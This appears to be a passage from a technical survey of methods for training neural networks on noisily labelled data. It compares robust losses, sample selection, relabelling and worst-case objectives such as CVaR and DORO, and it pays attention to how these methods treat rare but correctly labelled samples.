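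Ghosh and colleagues' condition for noise tolerance, which the previous section gave for two classes, also works for $K$ classes. For every prediction $f$, the losses under all possible labels have to add up to the same constant $C$. With symmetric noise at rate $\delta$, the expected loss of a prediction whose correct label is $y$ is then

$$(1-\delta)\,\ell(f,y) + \frac{\delta}{K-1}\big(C - \ell(f,y)\big) = \left(1 - \frac{\delta K}{K-1}\right)\ell(f,y) + \frac{\delta C}{K-1}$$

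As long as $\delta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the factor multiplying $\ell(f,y)$ is positive, and the best prediction doesn't change. Absolute error meets the condition because the values of $1-p_k$ add up to $K-1$. Cross-entropy doesn't meet it, because its losses add up to 23 when ten classes are equally likely, and the total grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. For generalised cross-entropy with ten classes and $q = 0.7$, the total varies only between 11.4 and 12.9, so it comes close to meeting the condition.

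This tolerance slows learning. A new network with 1,000 classes gives the correct class a probability of about 0.001, so a correct label's pull is about 0.001 under absolute error and 0.999 under cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy raises the pull to 0.008. Under absolute error, a correctly labelled sample with a probability of 0.01 pulls 25 times less than one with a probability of 0.5. A higher learning rate would not close this gap, because it would speed up all samples by the same factor. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) notes that networks trained with robust losses can learn too little from the data, and that these losses tend to fail when noise is heavy.

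### Clipping and trimming

Clipping limits the size of a gradient, such as the huge one that an overexposed frame can produce. Clipping the average gradient of a batch shortens the step without changing its direction, which the overexposed frame still largely determines. To reduce that frame's share of the average, the algorithm has to clip each sample's gradient before averaging.

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied per-sample clipping in a training method that saves memory by never computing the gradient directly. The method moves all the weights a small distance $\lambda$ in a random direction $u$ and then in the opposite direction, and measures how the loss of each sample $i$ changes:

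$$d_i = \frac{\ell_i(w + \lambda u) - \ell_i(w - \lambda u)}{2\lambda}$$

It limits each $d_i$ to the range from $-c$ to $c$, averages the results and moves the weights along $u$ accordingly. On average, this multiplies the gradient $g_i$ of a sample by

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sample whose gradient has length $c$ keeps 68% of its pull. One whose gradient is ten times as long keeps 8%, so it pulls only 17% harder than the first.

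Gollapudi and colleagues used this method to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model, on SNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they gave 30% of the training samples wrong labels, accuracy was 73.7% with clipping and 68.1% without. At 50%, the advantage disappeared. With ordinary gradients and no added noise, per-sample clipping raised accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.2%, in a single run. The study is therefore weak evidence that clipping helps in general, though it helps show which samples clipping affects.

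Trimming goes further and removes the worst-fitting samples from the update. The simplest version replaces the loss $\ell$ with $\min(\ell, c)$, which has no slope above the cut-off. With $c = 3$, a sample has no effect on the weights while the network gives its labelled class a probability below 0.05. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* adjusts the cut-off during training, and reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs with 80% of the training pixels corrupted. In such a task, other pixels usually show the same surfaces as the corrupted ones, but a lone training sample has no such support.

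*Step-E* (2025) removes high-loss samples in stages during training. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, this raised test accuracy by more than seven percentage points over standard training and worked better than filtering the data once. Godin (2025), in *Z-Error Loss for Training Neural Networks*, proposes removing samples that stand out from the rest of their batch. Correct samples of a rare kind could easily stand out too. A kind that occurs once in 10,000 images appears in about 1.3% of batches of 128, almost always as a single sample.

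### Early stopping

Because networks usually learn shared patterns before they fit wrong labels, an engineer can also end training early. In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) report results that show how much accuracy this could preserve. They fine-tuned part of a vision transformer for 70 passes on ten sets of medical images with symmetric label noise. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, accuracy fell from a peak of 96.3% to 70.6% by the end of training at 30% noise, and from 94.9% to 50.6% at 50% noise. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images, accuracy at 10% noise was as high after the last pass as at any earlier point.

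These peaks are an upper limit, because Moturu and colleagues found them using the test labels. An engineer would have to choose the stopping point on validation data, which may also contain wrong labels. Symmetric noise does little harm to this choice. With ten classes and 30% noise, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 63% and one of 80% as 57%, so the better network still scores higher. But if annotators make the same mistakes in the training and validation sets, a network that has learned those mistakes may score higher than one that hasn't.

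Early stopping also ends training on all samples at the same time. If one validation image in 10,000 shows a crawling pedestrian, learning to recognise her raises validation accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. An engineer who stops training when accuracy peaks may therefore stop before the network has learned that case.

### Loss correction with a noise matrix

Loss correction does not treat a large loss as suspicious. It uses the transition matrix of labelling error rates to undo the noise on average. With $a$ and $b$ again the shares of pedestrians and of other images that annotators mislabel, the corrected loss for an image labelled "pedestrian" is

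$$\frac{(1-b)\,\ell(f, \text{pedestrian}) - a\,\ell(f, \text{no pedestrian})}{1-a-b}$$

and for the other label the two classes and the two rates swap places. Natarajan and colleagues proved that the average of this loss over the labels an annotator might give equals the loss under the true label.

A rare case has few labels to average over. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) analyses a sample that appears $l$ times in the training set, each time with an independent label. Several very similar images would count as one such sample. Liu assumes that an uncorrected network reproduces the proportions of the recorded labels, as the network in the cats experiment roughly did. Under this assumption, loss correction is the same as training on corrected proportions.

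Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of both classes, and a share $r$ of the labels for a pedestrian is "pedestrian". The corrected share is $(r - 0.3)/0.4$. With many labels, $r$ is close to 0.7 and the corrected share is close to 1, as it should be. With three labels, the result depends on which way the majority falls:

| Correct labels out of three | Probability | Share for "pedestrian" before correction | After correction |
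|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 44% | 67% | 92% |
| 1 | 19% | 33% | 8% |
| 0 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The values in the first and last rows would fall outside 0 to 100%, so Liu caps them. A single label always falls into one of these two cases, so loss correction keeps a lone sample's recorded label even if it is wrong.

More generally, Liu proves that if some of the labels are wrong, correction gives a lower error than copying the recorded proportions with a probability of at least

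$$1 - e^{-2l\left(\frac{1}{2} - e_y\right)^2}$$

where $e_y$ is the noise rate for the true class. At 30% noise, this guarantees success with a probability of 86% for 25 appearances and 99.97% for 100. For small $l$, a second theorem gives a minimum probability that correction makes the error worse. Wrong labels on common cases do more damage to overall accuracy, but they are also easier to repair.

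Liu finds the same weakness in peer loss, a method that doesn't need the noise rates. It subtracts the loss on a randomly chosen image paired with another image's label, which discourages the network from fitting individual labels and pushes its predictions towards certainty. When most of the few labels for a rare case are wrong, the network becomes certain of the wrong answer. Label smoothing, which mixes each recorded label with an equal share for every class, does less harm then because it makes predictions less certain.

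### Selecting samples with small losses

Co-teaching trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network selects the samples with the smallest losses, and the other trains only on those. The two networks start from different weights and make partly different mistakes, so one can filter out some wrong labels that the other has begun to fit. An engineer has to set the share of samples to keep, usually from an estimate of the noise rate.

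DivideMix estimates from the losses themselves which samples are clean. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the distribution of losses and computes the probability $\lambda_i$ that sample $i$ belongs to the group with smaller losses. For samples it considers clean, the training target is a mixture:

$$\text{target}_i = \lambda_i \times \text{recorded label} + (1-\lambda_i) \times \text{network's prediction}$$

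It treats the remaining samples as unlabelled and trains on the networks' predictions for them, so their images still contribute to learning.

Both methods need mislabelled and correctly labelled samples to have different losses, but the difference shrinks as the network memorises the wrong labels. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 with 40% input-dependent noise. At one threshold, selection by loss found 41% of the samples it was meant to find after 10 passes, but only 18% after 60. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing the threshold, since a higher loss threshold lets in more wrong labels and a lower one excludes more correct labels.

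### Finding and relabelling errors

Other methods produce a list of suspect labels for someone to check, remove or change. Confident learning compares each recorded label with the predictions of a network that was not trained on that sample, so that memorisation cannot hide an error. For each class, it averages the probability that the network gives the class across samples with that label. If images labelled "pedestrian" get an average pedestrian probability of 0.8, an image labelled "no pedestrian" that gets 0.85 becomes a suspect. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) uses confident learning alongside AUM (area under the margin), which tracks, during training, the gap between the labelled class's score and the highest other score.

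Moturu and colleagues compared detectors on OrganSMNIST, a set of abdominal scans, with 20% symmetric label noise. They measured the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. It was 0.98 for their own method (LiNC), 0.87 for AUM, and 0.60 for counting how often the network "forgets" a sample.

LiNC gives each sample a trust value $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and trains on a mixture of the recorded label, with weight $\alpha_i$, and the network's prediction $p_i$, with weight $1-\alpha_i$. The trust value falls whenever

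$$-\log p_{i,\,\text{label}} > -\sum_c p_{i,c} \log p_{i,c}$$

that is, when the loss on the recorded label is larger than the network's uncertainty would lead one to expect. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "no pedestrian", the left side is 2.3 and the right side is 0.33. After five passes, LiNC sorts the trust values into three groups and eventually relabels the lowest group with the network's preferred class. In early tests with only two groups, it changed many correct labels.

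Relabelling helped on most datasets, but it did not remove the need for early stopping. At 50% noise, ordinary training at its best pass was more accurate than LiNC at its last pass on five of the ten datasets. On PathMNIST, ordinary training reached 94.9% accuracy and LiNC reached 80.3%.

A network that has learned from wrong labels is also a poor source of replacements. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* examined the targets produced during training on CIFAR-100 with human labels. Among the samples rated most likely to be clean, the network's proposed label matched the recorded one 99.7% of the time, but only 74.7% of the proposed labels were correct. This may be because the network's features come to fit the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 99.7% of mislabelled images had features in the network's last block that were closer to the centre of the wrong recorded class than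 to the centre of the true class, compared with 29.0% in the first block. The paper's method, TRACE, requires separate evidence for trusting the network's prediction, so doubt about a recorded label no longer counts automatically in favour of the replacement.

### Results on human label errors

*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* also compares methods on the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected, using both published results and its own replications. The table gives some of the test accuracies. ANNE, from 2025, also compares samples with their neighbours in the network's features.

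| Method | CIFAR-10, 9% noise | CIFAR-10, 17% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.8% | 83.8% | 67.7% | 47.8% |
| Co-teaching | 89.9% | 87.8% | 62.3% | 40.5% |
| DivideMix | 93.2% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 55.2% |
| DivideMix with TRACE | 93.6% | 93.2% | 89.8% | 56.0% |
| ANNE with TRACE | 96.8% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 66.6% |

Co-teaching helps at low noise rates but does worse than plain cross-entropy when 40% of labels are wrong. The methods that keep suspect images and replace their labels do much better, and newer ones considerably outperform DivideMix. TRACE adds only about half a percentage point on average.

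The size of the improvement over cross-entropy is uncertain because the baseline varies between papers. On the CIFAR-10 labels with 40% noise, cross-entropy reaches 67.7% here, 61.8% in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), and 77.7% in Wei and colleagues' work. The best result in the table, 93.5%, is also higher than the 92.9% that Wei and colleagues' network reached with the original labels. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from better training procedures rather than from how the methods handle noise.

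More importantly for safety, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images in every class, so a method could do well on them and still fail on rare classes.

### What happens to rare correct samples

A rare correct sample can have as large a loss as a mislabelled one, and a method that uses only the current loss cannot then treat the two differently. For example, if the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01 for a person crawling across the road, generalised cross-entropy reduces the weight of the correct label by 96%, as it would for a wrong label with the same probability.

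Suppose that 100 of 10,000 road images are mislabelled, and that 20 others are correctly labelled but show pedestrians in unusual postures. If all 120 have similarly large losses and an engineer removes the 100 with the largest, this will remove about 83 of the mislabelled images and about 17 of the 20 showing unusual postures. The noise rate falls from 1% to below 0.2%, so the cleaning has succeeded by the usual measure, even though it has removed most of the images of unusual postures.

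*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found an extreme case of this on DermaMNIST with 20% input-dependent noise. In the most common class, correctly labelled samples mostly had lower losses than mislabelled ones. In two rare classes, the correctly labelled samples had higher losses than most of the mislabelled samples in the dataset. Selection by small loss discarded every correctly labelled sample of those two classes early in training, and the network's accuracy on both was zero.

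Confident learning has a similar weakness, because it relies on the predictions of a network that was not trained on the sample, and such a network is likely to misclassify Feldman's lone samples. Automatically relabelling these samples can do more harm than removing them, since the crawling pedestrian would stay in the training set as an example of "no pedestrian".

Gollapudi and colleagues looked at which training samples their method clipped most often. One, clipped 389 times, paired a description of an excavator digging in cement with the sentence "a child was there", and was wrongly labelled as a pair in which the second follows from the first. Another, clipped 386 times, described people in an Asian city street with bright lights and glass buildings, followed by a sentence about people in front of brightly lit buildings. The right label for that pair is debatable. The two counts are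 too close to distinguish the mislabelled sample from the debatable one.

They then separated the effects of the two kinds. From 1,536 training samples, they formed a group with deliberately wrong labels (about 10%), a difficult group that the method had clipped more than 375 times in 10,000 steps (about 15%), and an easy group with the rest. They had not altered the labels of the difficult group, though some may have been wrong from the start. New models trained on different combinations reached these accuracies:

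| Training data | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Easy and difficult | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Easy and mislabelled | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| All three | 77.6% | 79.4% |

Without clipping, the model was more accurate when the difficult samples were left out, but leaving them out also made it overconfident. The share of its predictions with a confidence above 0.93 rose from about 23% to more than 53%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points. Clipping increased overconfidence more than leaving out the difficult samples did. On SNLI without added noise, the gap was about 2 points without clipping and 11 to 14 with it. Gollapudi and colleagues explain that difficult samples normally penalise a model for being too sure of itself, and that clipping weakens this penalty.

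This change hardly affects average accuracy on a test set. It directly affects a car that brakes when the estimated probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%, because an overconfident network may give an estimate below 1% when the real risk is 5%.

Several newer methods try to keep difficult samples. *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* (2025) sets a separate loss threshold for each class, so that a class with generally high losses isn't filtered out entirely. This would help a rare class such as cyclists in a dataset of cars, but not a rare posture within the pedestrian class. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* tracks how the network's confidence in a label changes during training, and recovers some correct labels that selection by loss had rejected. Wang and colleagues use a similar record to sort samples into clean, boundary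 and noisy groups. They train on the boundary group with generalised cross-entropy and ignore the labels of the noisy group.

*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) gives every sample a positive weight, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the labelled class, the highest probability it assigns to any class, and three adjustable parameters. The weight is about 1.6 when the network confidently contradicts the label, unless the parameters are very large, and between 1 and 2.5 for an easy sample. The crawling pedestrian therefore keeps a substantial weight, but so does a mislabelled sample whose label the network confidently contradicts.

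Methods that track a sample during training use more information than its latest loss alone provides. They may still fail on an isolated sample, because the network's confidence in its label may develop similarly whether the label is right or wrong.

### Collecting more labels for rare cases

Instead of dropping suspect samples, engineers can ask more people to label them. Liu's analysis indirectly supports this, since the trouble with rare cases is that they have too few labels. If each annotator has an independent 30% chance of error, the majority of three is wrong 22% of the time, the majority of five 16% and the majority of nine 10%. With a 10% chance of error, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. Relabelling each of the 120 suspect samples in the road example five times would take 600 labels, compared with 50,000 for the whole dataset.

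Real annotators' mistakes are not independent, because workers tend to make them on the same difficult images. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* reports noise rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% for the three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10. The majority label is wrong for 9.0% of images. If the mistakes were independent, two or more of the three labels would be wrong for only 8.3% of images, and the majority label could not be wrong more often than that. Asking more people to label a silhouette behind a van may therefore produce the same wrong answer more often. They need better information, such as video frames from a second later, when the man has stepped out.

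Checking only labels with a large loss also misses consistently wrong labels, because their losses end up small. Engineers therefore have to choose some images to check by their content, for example every image with a parked van near a crossing. Once several annotators have confirmed a rare sample's label, the sample should go back into training with its full cross-entropy weight, because a robust loss would keep suppressing it despite the confirmed label.

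## Methods that give the worst errors more weight, and their trouble with mislabelled samples

Robust losses limit the effect of badly fitted samples, including rare correct ones such as the crawling pedestrian. Some researchers instead give the most weight to the samples with the largest losses, to prevent a network from reaching a good average while still making a few serious errors. This works well when the labels are right, but when some are wrong, many of the largest losses come from mislabelled samples.

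### Why a few rare samples can be enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler use face detection to argue for minimising the largest loss. From typical images, a network can learn that a face is oval and has eyes, a nose and a mouth. Typical images rarely show whether an oval with only some of these features is a face, but a few atypical ones can, such as an image of a watermelon with marks that look like eyes.

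In one model, the training data mix a typical distribution with a rare one, and the network has to reach a low error on each separately. If 0.1% of the samples are rare, a network with an average error of 0.1% may be wrong about every rare sample.

If one collects as many rare samples as typical ones, the number of rare samples needed grows like $d$ divided by the target error, where $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that far fewer rare samples are enough under two conditions. The typical samples must rule out most classifiers, leaving a smaller family with dimension $d_1$, and any remaining classifier whose error on the rare cases exceeds the target must be wrong about at least a share $c$ of them. The number of rare samples needed then grows like $d_1/c$.

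Suppose the remaining classifiers are rules that each require some of four features: eyes, a nose, a mouth and skin colour. The correct rule requires all four. If each feature is the only one missing in at least an eighth of the rare images, every wrong rule fails on at least an eighth of them, so $c$ is 1/8. With a target error of 0.1% and $d = 100$, the first estimate is about 100,000 rare samples, while $d_1/c$ is $4 \times 8 = 32$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A rule that fails on an eighth of the rare images would get 32 out of 32 right by chance only 1.4% of the time.

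This works only if the labels of those few samples are right. If one of the 32 images is a watermelon labelled "face", the correct rule counts as wrong on it, so an algorithm that allows no training errors will reject that rule.

### A game between a sampler and a learner

Because training on random batches can't minimise the maximum directly, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler rewrite the problem as

$$\min_w \max_p \; \sum_{i=1}^m p_i\,\ell_i(w)$$

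where the $p_i$ are probabilities that add up to 1. For fixed weights $w$, the inner maximum puts all the probability on the worst sample. This makes training a game in which a sampler picks samples with large losses and a learner adjusts the network to reduce them.

The sampler keeps a number $q_i$ for each sample. Half the time it picks a sample uniformly at random, and half the time it picks with probability proportional to $q_i$. The learner takes an ordinary training step on the chosen sample, and the sampler multiplies that sample's $q_i$ by $e^{\eta \ell_i / p_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the sample's loss, $p_i$ is the overall probability of picking it, and $\eta$ is a small constant. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for some samples being picked less often than others. The algorithm stores the $q_i$ in a tree, so each pick and update takes about $\log m$ operations for $m$ samples. With 246,000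 samples, the tree has 18 levels.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that if the learner makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of samples, a majority vote among networks saved during training will assign every training sample its given label. In practice, the last network alone did almost as well.

The method was tested on a small convolutional network, trained with about 32,000 faces and 250,000 other patches cut from 30,000 photographs found through Google. With the sampler, the network reached zero training error after about 30 passes through the data. Ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. At that error rate, only about one in 12 random batches of 64 images contains a misclassified image. On test images, the error was 0.14% with the sampler and 0.35% without it.

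However, the researchers had first trained an ordinary network and kept only the samples for which its prediction matched the label. This filtering guaranteed that some network could fit all the data, and it probably removed most of the wrong labels. It also removed about one face in eight, presumably including many of the unusual ones. The experiment therefore shows that the sampler speeds up the last stage of training on clean data, but it provides little evidence about how the sampler handles wrong labels or the rarest faces.

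Without such a filter, one mislabelled sample can ruin the result. Suppose a dataset contains the same image twice, labelled "pedestrian" once and "no pedestrian" once. Whatever the network outputs for that image, one of the two losses is at least 0.69, the cross-entropy at a probability of 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 for every image is useless, but its largest loss is also 0.69, so no network can have a lower one.

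Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge the problem and suggest two known remedies. The first is to train on a random subset small enough to contain no outliers. With $k$ outliers among $m$ samples, their example uses a subset of $m/(100k)$ samples and requires about 4,600 rare samples for every outlier. For 10,000 road images with 100 wrong labels, the subset would be one image. The second remedy lets the algorithm ignore up to $K$ samples and minimise the largest loss among the rest. This is more practical, but the engineer has to choose $K$, and the algorithm may ignore samples that are rare but correct.

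### Objectives between the average and the maximum

Several objectives put more weight on large losses than the average does, without depending on a single sample.

Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, use the mean of the $k$ largest losses. This equals the maximum loss when $k = 1$ and the average loss over all $m$ samples when $k = m$.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) expresses the same idea as a fraction. It is the mean loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the samples:

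$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_s \left\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max(\ell_i - s,\, 0) \right\}$$

The best value of $s$ is the loss that separates the worst share from the rest. This form avoids sorting the whole dataset. Training adjusts $s$ and the network together, and only samples with a loss above $s$ change the weights.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is more general. It gives the samples new weights $q_i$, which add up to 1, and minimises the loss under the worst choice of these weights:

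$$\max_q \sum_{i=1}^m q_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(q) \leq \rho$$

where $D$ measures how far the new weights are from equal ones and $\rho$ sets the limit. If $\rho$ is zero, the result is the average, and with a large enough $\rho$ most choices of $D$ give the maximum. CVaR is the case in which no sample's weight may exceed $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight. Another common choice, $\chi^2$-DRO, limits half the mean of $(m q_i - 1)^2$. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that a limit of about $1/m$ has nearly the same effect as adding a multiple of the losses' standard deviation to the average. Much larger limits protect the worst-off part of the data.

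The tilted loss, studied by Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, has no sharp cut-off:

$$\frac{1}{t} \log \left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m e^{t \ell_i} \right)$$

The gradient of the tilted loss weights each sample in proportion to $e^{t\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the sample's loss. As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the maximum. A negative $t$ reduces the weight of large losses, as the robust losses in the previous section do. For linear regression and similar models, Li and colleagues prove that raising a positive $t$ never increases the largest loss at the solution and never reduces the average loss there. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2023), a longer version of the work, reports that training took at most two to three times as long as training on the average loss.

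CVaR and DRO are attractive mainly because they can protect groups that nobody has identified. $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the mean loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data, so no group that makes up at least that share can have a higher mean loss. An engineer can therefore protect every kind of image that makes up at least 5% of a dataset without listing the kinds.

### Ten losses

Suppose a training set has ten samples. Eight ordinary ones have a loss of 0.1, a rare but correctly labelled sample has a loss of 2, and a mislabelled sample has a loss of 5. The table shows the value of each objective and how it divides the weight among the samples.

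| Objective | Value | Weight of mislabelled sample | Weight of rare correct sample | Weight of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 3.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Tilted, $t = 1$ | 2.8 | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO, $\rho = 8$ | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tilted, $t = -2$ | 0.21 | 0.0007% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Largest loss dropped, then worst 20% of the rest | 1.16 | 0% | 56% | 44% |

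CVaR gives both the rare sample and the mislabelled one five times their ordinary weight, and the mislabelled one contributes 5 of the 7 units of loss. The tilted loss with $t = 1$ gives the rare sample less weight than ordinary averaging does. For $\chi^2$-DRO, the limit $\rho = 8$ protects any group that makes up at least 20% of the data, but it is loose enough to let all the weight fall on the mislabelled sample. Reversing the tilt removes the mislabelled sample's influence and nearly all of the rare sample's.

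The last row combines both approaches by dropping the largest loss and then averaging the worst 20% of the remaining nine. That 20% is 1.8 samples, so the mean is $(2 + 0.8 \times 0.1)/1.8$, or about 1.16. Most of the weight now goes to the rare sample.

*Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a rule that drops a set number of the largest losses and averages the next few. In synthetic datasets of 200 points with one outlier, a linear classifier did poorly when trained to minimise the average loss, the maximum loss or the mean of the largest losses, because the outlier affected all three. Hu and colleagues say that the rule can completely remove the influence of outliers if their proportion is known.

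Knowing the proportion of wrong labels is not enough, however. Suppose the rare correct sample has a loss of 5 and the mislabelled one has a loss of 2. The rule then drops the rare sample and gives 56% of the weight to the wrong label. The proportion of wrong labels is still one in ten and the list of losses is unchanged, so no rule based only on the current losses can be right in both cases.

### Concentrating the noise

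Real datasets contain many wrong labels, and CVaR concentrates them. Suppose a network can't distinguish the mislabelled samples from the others, and gives all of them the same probability $p$ for the true class. If a share $\delta$ of the labels is wrong and $p$ is above 0.5, the mislabelled samples have the largest losses. As long as $\delta$ is below $\alpha$, the worst share $\alpha$ contains all of them, and

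$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\frac{\delta}{\alpha} \log(1-p) - \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right) \log p$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy for a noise rate of $\delta/\alpha$ instead of $\delta$. With 1% noise, training on the average loss gives $p = 0.99$, while training on the worst 20% of samples gives 0.95 and the worst 5% gives 0.80. At the worst 2%, half of the selected labels are wrong and $p$ falls to 0.5.

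Fan and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier minimising the mean of the $k$ largest losses may fail to choose the more likely class if $k/m$ is below the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the recorded labels. Wrong labels raise that rate. For the hinge loss, which is common, $k/m$ above twice that rate is enough to avoid the problem, which matches the cross-entropy example.

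These methods therefore give unidentified groups limited protection in practice. To protect a posture that appears in one image in 10,000, an engineer would need $\alpha = 0.0001$. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the dataset contains ten times as many mislabelled samples as the worst share can hold.

CVaR changes the predicted probabilities even when every label is right. If 1% of a large set of similar images show a pedestrian, a network trained on the worst 10% of losses learns to give each image a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01. A decision threshold calculated from the costs of misses and false alarms assumes accurate probabilities, so the engineer has to reset it for this network.

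### The COMPAS experiment

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested in *DORO* how far outliers explain DRO's often poor results on real data. They used COMPAS, which has 5,049 training samples and is used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. They trained a small network with the average loss, with CVaR and with $\chi^2$-DRO, and measured accuracy overall and for the worst of four overlapping groups: white people, people of other races, men and women.

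On the original data, both DRO methods were less accurate than average-loss training, even for the worst group. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training, although the loss they were minimising fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the optimisation was working and the data caused these problems.

They then trained a network with the average loss, removed the 200 samples with the largest losses, and repeated the process with a new network on the rest. After five rounds they had removed 1,000 samples. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in this reduced set, average-loss training became only slightly worse, but both DRO methods lost accuracy and became unstable again.

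The last step gives the strongest evidence, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves and changed nothing else. The removal step is harder to interpret because it took out a fifth of the data, and the removed samples weren't necessarily faulty. Average-loss training was only about 69% accurate on COMPAS, so nearly a third of the outcomes differed from the prediction. Many of the 1,000 removed samples were probably correct records of people whose behaviour the available information couldn't predict. Zhai and colleagues say that the procedure may miss some outliers and remove some ordinary samples.

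Unpredictable outcomes harm CVaR in the same way as wrong labels. If 30% is close to the lowest possible error rate on these data, Fan and colleagues' result implies that concentrating on less than the worst 30% or so of samples could lead to the wrong classifier, and cleaning the labels would not help.

### DORO

Zhai and colleagues' method, Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization (DORO), applies the rule from the last row of the table during training. For each batch it

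1. computes the loss of every sample and sorts them,
2. drops the share $\varepsilon$ with the largest losses,
3. computes CVaR or another DRO loss on the rest, and
4. takes one training step to reduce that loss.

The method rounds down the number of samples it drops from each batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, it drops none from a batch of 128, and a batch needs at least 200 samples for it to drop any.

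The theory assumes that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from the true distribution and the remaining share $\varepsilon$ from any other source, however harmful. Zhai and colleagues prove that the network with the smallest DORO loss then has a CVaR on clean data close to the lowest possible. If the mean squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$, the gap is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where the constant depends on $\alpha$. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound in general, except by a smaller constant. Roughly, DORO drops harmful samples with very large losses, and those with smaller losses can do only limited damage.

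A second theorem concerns the worst group. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the mean loss of any group is at most three times the DORO version of CVaR or

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha} \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

whichever is larger. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, this second quantity is about $1.1\,\sigma$. For a group that makes up 0.8% of the data it is about $27\,\sigma$, which is too loose to be useful. Some looseness is unavoidable, because a rule that may drop 0.5% of the samples could drop more than half of such a group.

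Besides COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues used CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the task is to recognise toxic ones. Each of these has 16 groups. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
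| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on the corresponding DRO method every time, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. On CelebA, CVaR alone raised the worst group's accuracy by 12 points, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%, a large loss if the other groups also matter.

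DORO also made training steadier, but average-loss training was steadier still. On CelebA, the standard deviation of the worst group's accuracy between passes was 21 percentage points under CVaR, 17 under CVaR with DORO and 9 under average-loss training. With swings this large, the result depends heavily on which pass the engineer keeps the model from.

Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels, but used them to select the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data and to tune $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ for worst-group accuracy. They tried several ways to choose a network without group labels and found none satisfactory. An engineer who doesn't know the groups would therefore probably get worse results than those in the table.

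The outlier fraction $\varepsilon$ is also hard to set, because the theory requires it to be at least as large as the real share of outliers, which is usually unknown. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose with $\varepsilon$, was highest at 0.005, and then fell. Zhai and colleagues guess that 0.005 is close to the real noise rate, but they didn't check the labels. Accuracy could also have fallen above 0.005 because the method dropped too many correct samples from small groups, since CelebA's smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data.

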